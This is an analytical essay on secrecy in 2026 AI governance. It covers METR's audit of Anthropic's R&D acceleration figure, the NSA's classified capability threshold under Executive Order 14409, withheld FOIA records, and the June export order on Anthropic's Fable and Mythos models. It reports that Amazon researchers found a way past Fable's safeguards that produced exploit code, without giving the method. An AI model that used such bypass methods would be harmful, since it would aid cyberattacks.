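An auditor reads the hidden evidence and tells everyone else whether it supports the company's claims. METR's work shows that this can catch a misleading statement. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report acknowledging that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In a private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public statement was literally true, and nobody with only the public version could have discovered that it was misleading. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research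 group says*.

METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

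Readers still need to know what an auditor was asked to check, because an auditor who supports a conclusion has not necessarily approved the secrecy of the evidence behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, but does not assess whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

Independence is also a matter of degree. METR accepts no payment for this work, but KSL reports that AI companies have given it the model access it needs for its research, free of charge. Anthropic invited METR to do its review, and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. A House of Commons committee heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, published by the Society for Computers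 & Law, reports that the committee wants a regulator with the power to require independent verification of safety claims. If the regulator also chose the auditor, a company could not replace a critical one.

### Reproduction by a second tester

A second tester doesn't need to see the first one's evidence if it can produce its own. The West Virginia researchers who exposed Volkswagen tested its cars with portable instruments and without access to the company's software. In the AI exam, a second laboratory could write its own 100 questions from the published description of the skills and test the same model. The regulator would keep its questions secret, and the developer would learn whether the result depends on those particular questions.

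Suppose two laboratories each wrongly judge 10 per cent of harmless models dangerous, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires both to agree will wrongly flag only 1 per cent of harmless models. But if each laboratory correctly identifies 90 per cent of dangerous models, the same rule will catch only 81 per cent of them. The errors may also not be independent. If both laboratories mistake a backup command for an attack, the second will repeat the first one's error.

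Two honestly run tests can also give different scores by chance. If a model can answer 70 per cent of all possible questions, its scores on two random sets of 100 will differ by eight marks or more about a quarter of the time. Scores of 74 in one laboratory and 66 in the other therefore do not show that either laboratory made a mistake. The regulator should decide in advance how to handle such differences, for example by averaging the scores or ordering a longer exam.

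A second tester can reproduce a finding only with access to what the first tester examined. Anyone with access to an AI model can test it again, but only Anthropic has the training records that METR examined. Public information is a poor substitute for those records. thezvi argues that the acceleration in progress is clear only when internal models are included, and that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. An outsider who tried to reproduce METR's finding from public data might therefore have wrongly rejected it.

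### Inspection under a protective order

American judges often let one side in a lawsuit read the other's trade secrets under a protective order. This is easier than giving a lawyer access to classified evidence, because nobody needs a security clearance. The developer can choose an engineer to review the evidence, and she can spot technical details, such as a backup command, that a special advocate would miss. She usually may not work for a competitor of the secret's owner, which in a small field may exclude many of the people who would understand the evidence.

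The owner may refuse even confidential inspection if no court can compel it. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wants the new regulator, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, citing the same two reasons as McCandlish (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

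Byrne has the better argument about commercial harm, since a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let members read the report in a supervised room without giving them copies. The members would probably need a technical adviser, because METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

An engineer inspecting an AI marking system should be able to run it as well as read it, because she can learn very little from reading its billions of numbers. She could replace the word "exploit" with "procedure" in a disputed answer, leave the commands unchanged, and resubmit it. If the system no longer counts the answer as an attack, she has good evidence that it is reacting to vocabulary, even though neither she nor the regulator can explain how it reaches its decisions.

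## The classified threshold for American AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, which set up a system similar to the imaginary exam, in which officials test AI models for such skills against a threshold that the public cannot see.

### What the order provides

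The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified "benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, so the threshold in effect defines it. Earlier federal rules had used training compute instead.

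In the text printed in the Federal Register, three agencies develop the process together: the Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. The order then reserves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult other officials. Grammatically, the phrase seems to refer to the choice of threshold. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to include deciding whether a particular model has reached the threshold. If that is right, the same official sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it. Liu objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

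The order directs officials to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not require them to tell a developer the threshold. A developer might therefore learn its model's score without learning how close that score is to the threshold.

The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also help officials choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public release, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

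Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Agencies could still require permission if other laws let them, because another section preserves whatever powers they already have. The order also prevents anyone from suing to enforce it. If officials kept a model for 45 days, its developer could not sue over the missed limit unless some other law gave it a claim.

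### Whether a company can refuse

The White House presents the scheme as voluntary and light. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, and Trump called off its signing because he feared it would slow American companies. His adviser David Sacks said the change to 30 days let companies comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

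Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, replied that only the second step is optional. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, because the NSA can test them as any customer could. His point is weaker for unreleased models, which the NSA can hardly measure unless the developer hands them over.

The label carries no penalty under the order, but it could still matter. In the dispute over broadcasters' swear words, the Supreme Court recognised that an official finding can harm a company that has paid no fine. A bank might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA had called dangerous, and other agencies might cite the label when using their own powers.

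The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, thinks OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

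Two of the three factors from the *Vullo* case support this. Officials had just shown that they had the power to stop a model, and OpenAI changed its plans when they asked. The evidence on what officials communicated is much weaker, because nobody has published a message that links their request to a threat. OpenAI may have had reasons of its own to agree. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Altman later called the government's review of another model, Astra, "productive". That comment doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed willingly, because a company that depended on officials' goodwill would also say it.

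A company thinking of refusing would also remember Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which had produced one ruling for Anthropic and one against it by the end of September. The company could not count on judges to protect it, let alone quickly.

By late June, the consequences of refusing were probably too severe for the largest developers to reasonably accept, which makes the scheme coercive by the definition used earlier, although the pressure came from powers outside the order. The best evidence against this would be a company that declined the review, released its model and suffered no consequences. But CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part, so outsiders can't tell whether such a company exists. The White House could help its case by publishing the number of refusals.

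### How the framework stayed private

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies that, according to Fortune (2026), included Meta and Nvidia. Everyone else had to rely on leaks. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that the order does not require officials to publish the framework. An official told Axios on 3 August that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified.

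According to the leaks, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Closed-source means that the developer does not release the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". If so, even companies that have read the framework must deal with a vague term as well as a classified number. An official could decide that a model is covered because it is "state-of-the-art", even if it fell short of the classified number.

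The leaked version also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer could therefore avoid review by releasing a dangerous model's weights, and could never recall the copies. Keeping T secret doesn't close this gap, because a developer can avoid review this way without knowing T. Few developers would give away a valuable product just to avoid a month's review, but some release open models anyway.

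According to reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), the government would also hold each model in a high-security environment and log who used it, and the company would restrict its own employees' access during the review. A company deciding whether to join would want to know these terms before August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

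The public also lost a source of information about AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had tested models and published some of its results. In June officials told it to pause the reports while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. *CAISI Letter* (2026), released by Senator Budd's office, argues that open findings help later researchers. Civil society groups called for the public release of the framework itself in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which warned of a loss of public trust.

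### Sixty pages withheld

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, says that one White House office took ten days to reply that it could not accept requests sent as attachments, and asked her to paste the text into an email.

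The group sued on 1 September. It argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking and that companies were already submitting models under rules that outsiders could not examine. It asked for the records by 30 September, when a law protecting companies that share cyber-threat information was due to expire. Later in September, the two sides agreed to narrow the request.

On 30 October the government refused to release any records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, and the news site Bot Mutiny describes the accompanying index, which identifies each withheld record without revealing its contents. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

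| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal advice and privilege) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |
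| Total: 30 records | 60 | |

The use of Exemption 1 to withhold the framework is surprising, because the exemption covers only properly classified information and an official referred to the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, part of the document may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later. A judge could ask who classified it and when, and why the government can't release a single sentence when the published order already lists the subjects the framework must cover.

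The other two grounds look weaker. Exemption 5 protects advice but not working law, and the government has finished this document and shown it to several companies. The government might answer that a voluntary framework isn't law, in which case its insistence that the scheme is optional would also help keep it secret. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which was due to expire in September. That Act protects threat information that companies share with the government, and it doesn't seem to cover terms that the government wrote for companies.

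The index still shows that officials were approving trusted partners from 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework and a day before OpenAI announced its restricted launch. The government says the names derive from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. If so, officials could still strike out names but would have less room to pick favourites than critics fear. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could give one political party's committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's, and outsiders cannot rule this out without the names.

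The only record the government identified on its legal authority was the May draft, which predates the signed order. The draft contains discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government has a good claim to protect confidential legal advice. But if officials have a settled view of what law allows the scheme, they apparently have not recorded it in any other document.

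Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November. A judge can read the seven-page framework privately before deciding.

### Reasons for keeping the standard secret

The strongest reasons for secrecy concern the test. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) is very critical of the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the test has a model break into a copy of a real power company's network, publishing it would give attackers instructions.

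A column in Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start in offensive as well as defensive hacking, which any government would want to keep private. That is a reason to hide what the NSA learns from a model, but not the terms on which a company hands the model over. Early access also gives the NSA an interest in a low threshold, since it may see each additional covered model a month early. An outside check on the threshold is more valuable when the official who sets it benefits from keeping it low.

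According to the same column, there may not be much to hide. It compares AI testing to aviation in the 1920s, before decades of accidents and research made flying safe, and concludes that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Officials may well be unsure where the threshold should be, but that is a reason to revise it often, which they can do in public. A number published too early could give the public false confidence or stay in force after officials knew better, but outside researchers are more likely to improve an immature test if they can see how it works. El-Mallawany reports that Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, has argued for public, standardised testing tools.

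The White House has a harder time defending secrecy as a way to prevent gaming, because that argument is difficult to reconcile with Sacks's claim that companies can fit the review in without delaying a release. Suppose a new model will earn $5 million a day. If the label delays its release by 30 days, avoiding the label is worth $150 million, and a developer could spend a great deal on masking. If Sacks is right and the review causes no delay, avoiding the label is worth very little, hardly anyone would bother to cheat, and there is little reason to keep the threshold secret to prevent it.

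The companies best placed to cheat are also the ones that know the most about the threshold. The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complains that a handful of large companies will learn the standards and can act accordingly. These companies may not have seen the classified threshold, but each will find out which of its own models counted as covered. A company that submits four or five models a year and runs its own tests on all of them will soon have a fair idea of where the threshold is, while a start-up submitting its first model will not.

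### What the critics would publish

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before its release and that some of the testing should stay classified. She first proposes that the government publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will need one. She cites the export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that needed a licence but kept its methods of assessment secret.

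Anyone can count a key length, but two careful engineers could disagree about whether a model that needs one hint "can carry out a cyberattack without human help". Publishing the categories would still let a developer of medical software know that it can ignore the scheme, and would make it possible to notice when a benchmark no longer tests what it was meant to. De Mooy would add a public screen based on computing power or capability, although she recognises that dangerous models can fall below a compute threshold.

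Her second proposal is a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. The limit matters because companies may in practice wait for approval, as OpenAI did for 12 days in the summer, even though a truly voluntary scheme would let them release a model whenever they like. The risk is that a dangerous model is released because the testers were short of staff. Officials could still stop it under other laws, but they would have to do so openly and give a reason that a court could examine.

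De Mooy also wants each review to end in one of five results, from "proceed" to restriction under a named law, with written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. The developer would see the evidence, apart from narrow security redactions. These protections would have to come from Congress or the framework, since the order disclaims any enforceable rights. Written reasons would be useful even without an appeal. For example, if the NSA wrote that a model had broken into a simulated network in three of 20 tries, the developer's engineers could try to reproduce the result.

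For the public, she proposes yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. This would be the easiest of her proposals to adopt. The figures would reveal nothing about the test, and they would show whether reviews, which can take up to 30 days, usually take ten days or the full 30. A small drawback is that, with only a few reviews a year, readers could sometimes match a result to a company.

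Liu's proposal addresses the NSA's double role by having government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmark, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from AI developers. However, they are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they checked. They could probably catch a technical mistake, such as a test that counts harmless commands as attacks, but might be slower to say that the NSA had set the threshold too low. A second assessor chosen by Congress could help with that. Liu also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would let a rural hospital see whether it could apply.

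None of these proposals requires the government to publish the exact threshold or the test. The Center for American Progress goes further and asks Congress to pass a law creating a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. That would meet Kitrosser's demand that any secret action rest on a public law. It would also replace a scheme that is voluntary, at least on paper, with a mandatory one.

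### The scheme on Manes's measures

The White House has kept two secrets, so the table scores each on the earlier scale, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (the worst case).

| Measure | Classified threshold | Unpublished framework |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on outsiders | 2: the label has no legal penalty but invites a review that is hard to refuse | 3: it governs who gets a powerful model early and who waits |
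| Foreseeability | 2: the order names cyber capabilities but gives no level | 2: the order lists the subjects, but few readers would have guessed that open models are exempt |
| Detail disclosed | 3: no range, examples or error rates | 3: headings in the order, and otherwise only leaks |
| Duration | 4: the order sets no end date | 4: officials have promised no release |
| Depth | 2: its existence is public, but only insiders know its value | 2: several companies have read it, while the public has not |

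The scores in the first row are the most debatable. Anyone who accepts the White House's description of the scheme as voluntary would lower both by at least one, while someone who considers it disguised licensing would raise them. The depth scores depend on who has seen the documents as well as how many people have. The known readers are officials and large AI companies, and neither group has much reason to complain on behalf of a small competitor. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified report to Congress or give a role to Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office.

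These results fall between the sealed and bounded versions of the exam rule. The scheme does better than the sealed version mainly because President Trump announced it in a public order. It scores worst on duration, which is also the easiest to improve. Officials could keep this year's test secret and still promise to publish last year's threshold every January, or to release the framework within six months except for passages a judge had agreed to protect.

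### The companies' own standards

On 29 September, while the framework was still hidden, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

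The Accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and a board committee receives the reports. The companies also promise to meet and "establish standards and best practices". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

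The published text of the Accord does not use the NSA's threshold. It refers only to companies that train and deploy frontier models. A model could therefore fall under the Accord without being a covered frontier model, and the companies' auditors may never learn whether it is one.

It is unclear whether the public will see the standards the companies agree on. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the Accord's commitments, and none of the quoted ones mentions publication. But the administration did publish the Accord itself, and one of the Accord's stated aims is to build trust with customers and the public, which unpublished standards would do little to achieve.

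If the companies alone hold the standards, the public can't get them through the Freedom of Information Act, which covers only government records. Copies sent to the White House might count as government records, but the government could claim they contain confidential business information, as it did for the lists of trusted partners. Some of the standards may still appear, with redactions, in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish.

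The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An agency that did so would normally have to publish the rule and invite comments on it. Until then, a company could announce that it had passed its audit, but readers would need the standards to know whether the auditor had tested the company's models for hacking skills or only confirmed that the company had a team to test them.

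## The June 2026 export order against two AI models

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for voluntary reviews, his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down that evening. The department did not publish its order, the standard behind it or the evidence.

### Eighteen days in June

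Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term includes a Canadian engineer working in California on a temporary visa, so the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

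Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access to models that the order still allowed them to use. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But if Anthropic had kept the models running and misjudged even a few users' nationality, it would have breached the order.

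On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he left Fable restricted and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

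### An "is informed" letter

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses these letters to tell a company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that the government had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

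Confidential letters make sense when officials know something about a particular buyer. If they learn that a customer for machine parts is a front for a foreign army, they can warn the manufacturer without alerting the customer. The June letter instead restricted two products for every foreign customer.

The order cited two legal grounds, according to lawyers at Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

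The military-intelligence ground fit poorly with an order that also covered Canadians and the French. The Mayer Brown lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but know of no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also did not have to use a private letter, because section 744.22 lets it impose such a requirement through a notice in the Federal Register.

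Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. An export normally means sending an item abroad, and a "deemed export" means releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic's customers receive no such item, technology or source code, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers and customers get only answers to their questions.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also advised that running software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

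The government could reply that technology can leak through a model's answers, because a rival can put an enormous number of questions to the model and train its own on the replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

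Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but the letter controlled the models themselves. The government's legal case was strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them were people Anthropic might need to fix the problem.

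### What is documented and what is second-hand

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so its wording is now settled. Reuters, working from a copy of the letter, reported in a story carried by Dawn that Lutnick feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

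On the night of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards. But it had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said other models already on sale could find the same software weaknesses.

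Anthropic's later account confirms that the report came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company. In one case, Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. It adds that government testers at CAISI agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the changes Anthropic made in June. Anthropic itself reported these results, but it named the eight models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

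David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. By Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable could work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had tried to get a pause. But Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Nobody has published a message that would settle which account is right.

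Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a claim from a single source that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

The reports about China could explain why the order covered Mythos, though this is only an inference from the order's terms. A gap in Fable's safeguards is a reason to restrict Fable, but it doesn't clearly explain restricting Mythos, whose partners already had a version with fewer safeguards. If officials distrusted some of those partners, they had a reason to restrict Mythos too, and to return it first to a list of approved American institutions, as they did.

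### Whether Anthropic could have known the standard

In the exam for AI models, a developer that didn't know the threshold T still knew that there was one. Anthropic, by contrast, had no reason to think that officials had chosen any level of risk in advance, and Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Even a judge or legislator with a security clearance would have had no standard to check the decision against.

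Hoefer describes two standards officials might have had in mind. Under an incremental-risk standard, they would restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's findings did not meet that standard. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other models have it too. Fable might qualify under that standard, but so would its competitors, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict.

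Officials could defend treating Fable differently on sensible grounds. It has the same underlying model as Mythos, so even a small gap in its safeguards might lead someone to a larger one that exposes much more dangerous abilities. But Anthropic would have needed to know before the launch that officials would judge Fable by the abilities behind its safeguards as well as by what testers had actually obtained.

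Without a public standard to check the order against, outsiders also couldn't rule out that a grudge had motivated it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and his department was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's removal from military supply chains.

The government could publish a standard without revealing how to defeat anyone's safeguards. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and list them in an existing category for newly controlled items. Anthropic has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each method of getting past safeguards on four questions:

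- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it make possible?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others obtain it?

Companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so officials should decide which scores justify a restriction. A developer could then test a new model against the scale and correct a serious weakness before release.

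### Reasons and evidence

The letter stated a concern but not the facts behind it. Ralls, the Chinese-owned wind farm company, had won its case because nobody told it what worried the officials reviewing its purchase. Anthropic was slightly better off because it correctly guessed that the Amazon report mattered, and it could rerun the tests. But if officials suspected a partner and never said so, Anthropic could not respond. It might have spent two weeks improving Fable's safeguards when the government's real objection was to a customer.

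On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the missing information. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains 12 questions, including what tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. The members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private, so secrecy alone did not justify withholding the answers.

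### Review and the way out

Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the order in court. With limited exceptions, the U.S. Code exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. A company therefore can't bring the usual claim that an agency acted unreasonably or lacked evidence. It can still try to argue that officials exceeded their powers under the statute or violated the Constitution.

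A customer, Legion LegalTech, made the argument about statutory powers instead. The Californian company builds software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. It sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports. Anthropic did not join the case and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. It was negotiating daily with the department that had shut down its best products, so it had good reason to avoid a second fight in court.

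Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had withdrawn its case. No judge had decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so the department could send another company the same kind of letter.

The letter told Anthropic to apply for a licence, but not what it would have to show to get one. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without explaining either. When he lifted the controls, Fox Business could not establish which changes had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

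Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended work it was already doing, and it may have been glad to make them all. But computing power for research does not fix a safeguard in Fable. When officials do not define what will end a restriction, a company losing customers has to keep making offers until they accept one.

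### Acting first and reviewing later

The government's best reply is that it had no time for any of this. Hoefer accepts that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof may act too late. If they honestly believed that attackers could soon use Fable against a hospital or a power company, they were right to stop it before holding a hearing. American law often allows the government to act before a hearing, as the D.C. Circuit later did when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military supply chains.

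Hasty restrictions can also damage security. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems also lost access to it. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other countries' technology. He also doubts that any technical fix is permanent, so a government that waited for perfect safeguards might never lift an order.

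Urgency can excuse the lack of a formal hearing on 12 June, but it is a weaker excuse for giving so little information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly had several calls with senior officials before the letter arrived. Officials could have said exactly what they feared on one of those calls and sent the supporting report. Once Anthropic had switched off the models that evening, continuing to withhold the details did nothing to stop an attack. Officials could also have explained the problem to the company in confidence, without revealing the method to anyone else.

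A prompt review after the event would have needed roughly these steps.

1. Within a day, officials give Anthropic written reasons and the evidence for them, with any informants' names removed. They say whether they are worried about Fable's safeguards, Mythos's partners or both.

2. Within three days, Anthropic's engineers answer in person. Its technical staff did meet Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, but without such written reasons they had to discover the government's concerns through negotiation.

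3. Within a week, an independent tester tries the reported method on Fable and several competing models. CAISI has the skills but belongs to the Commerce Department, so a second tester from outside would make the result more credible.

4. In the same week, officials drop any part of the order that the evidence doesn't support. They could have exempted Anthropic's foreign engineers at this point, instead of two weeks after the order.

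5. After 14 days, the order lapses unless a different senior official renews it in writing and states what Anthropic must do to end it. A judge can review the renewal, reading secret evidence in private if necessary.

6. When the order ends, the government publishes its findings without describing the method.

The department finished its work in 18 days, much faster than most lawsuits, and its spokesman cited that speed in its defence. But the officials who had imposed the order also decided when to lift it, through a settlement with the company. In his announcement, Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models, which could mean that Anthropic had reduced a serious danger or that the danger had been small from the start.
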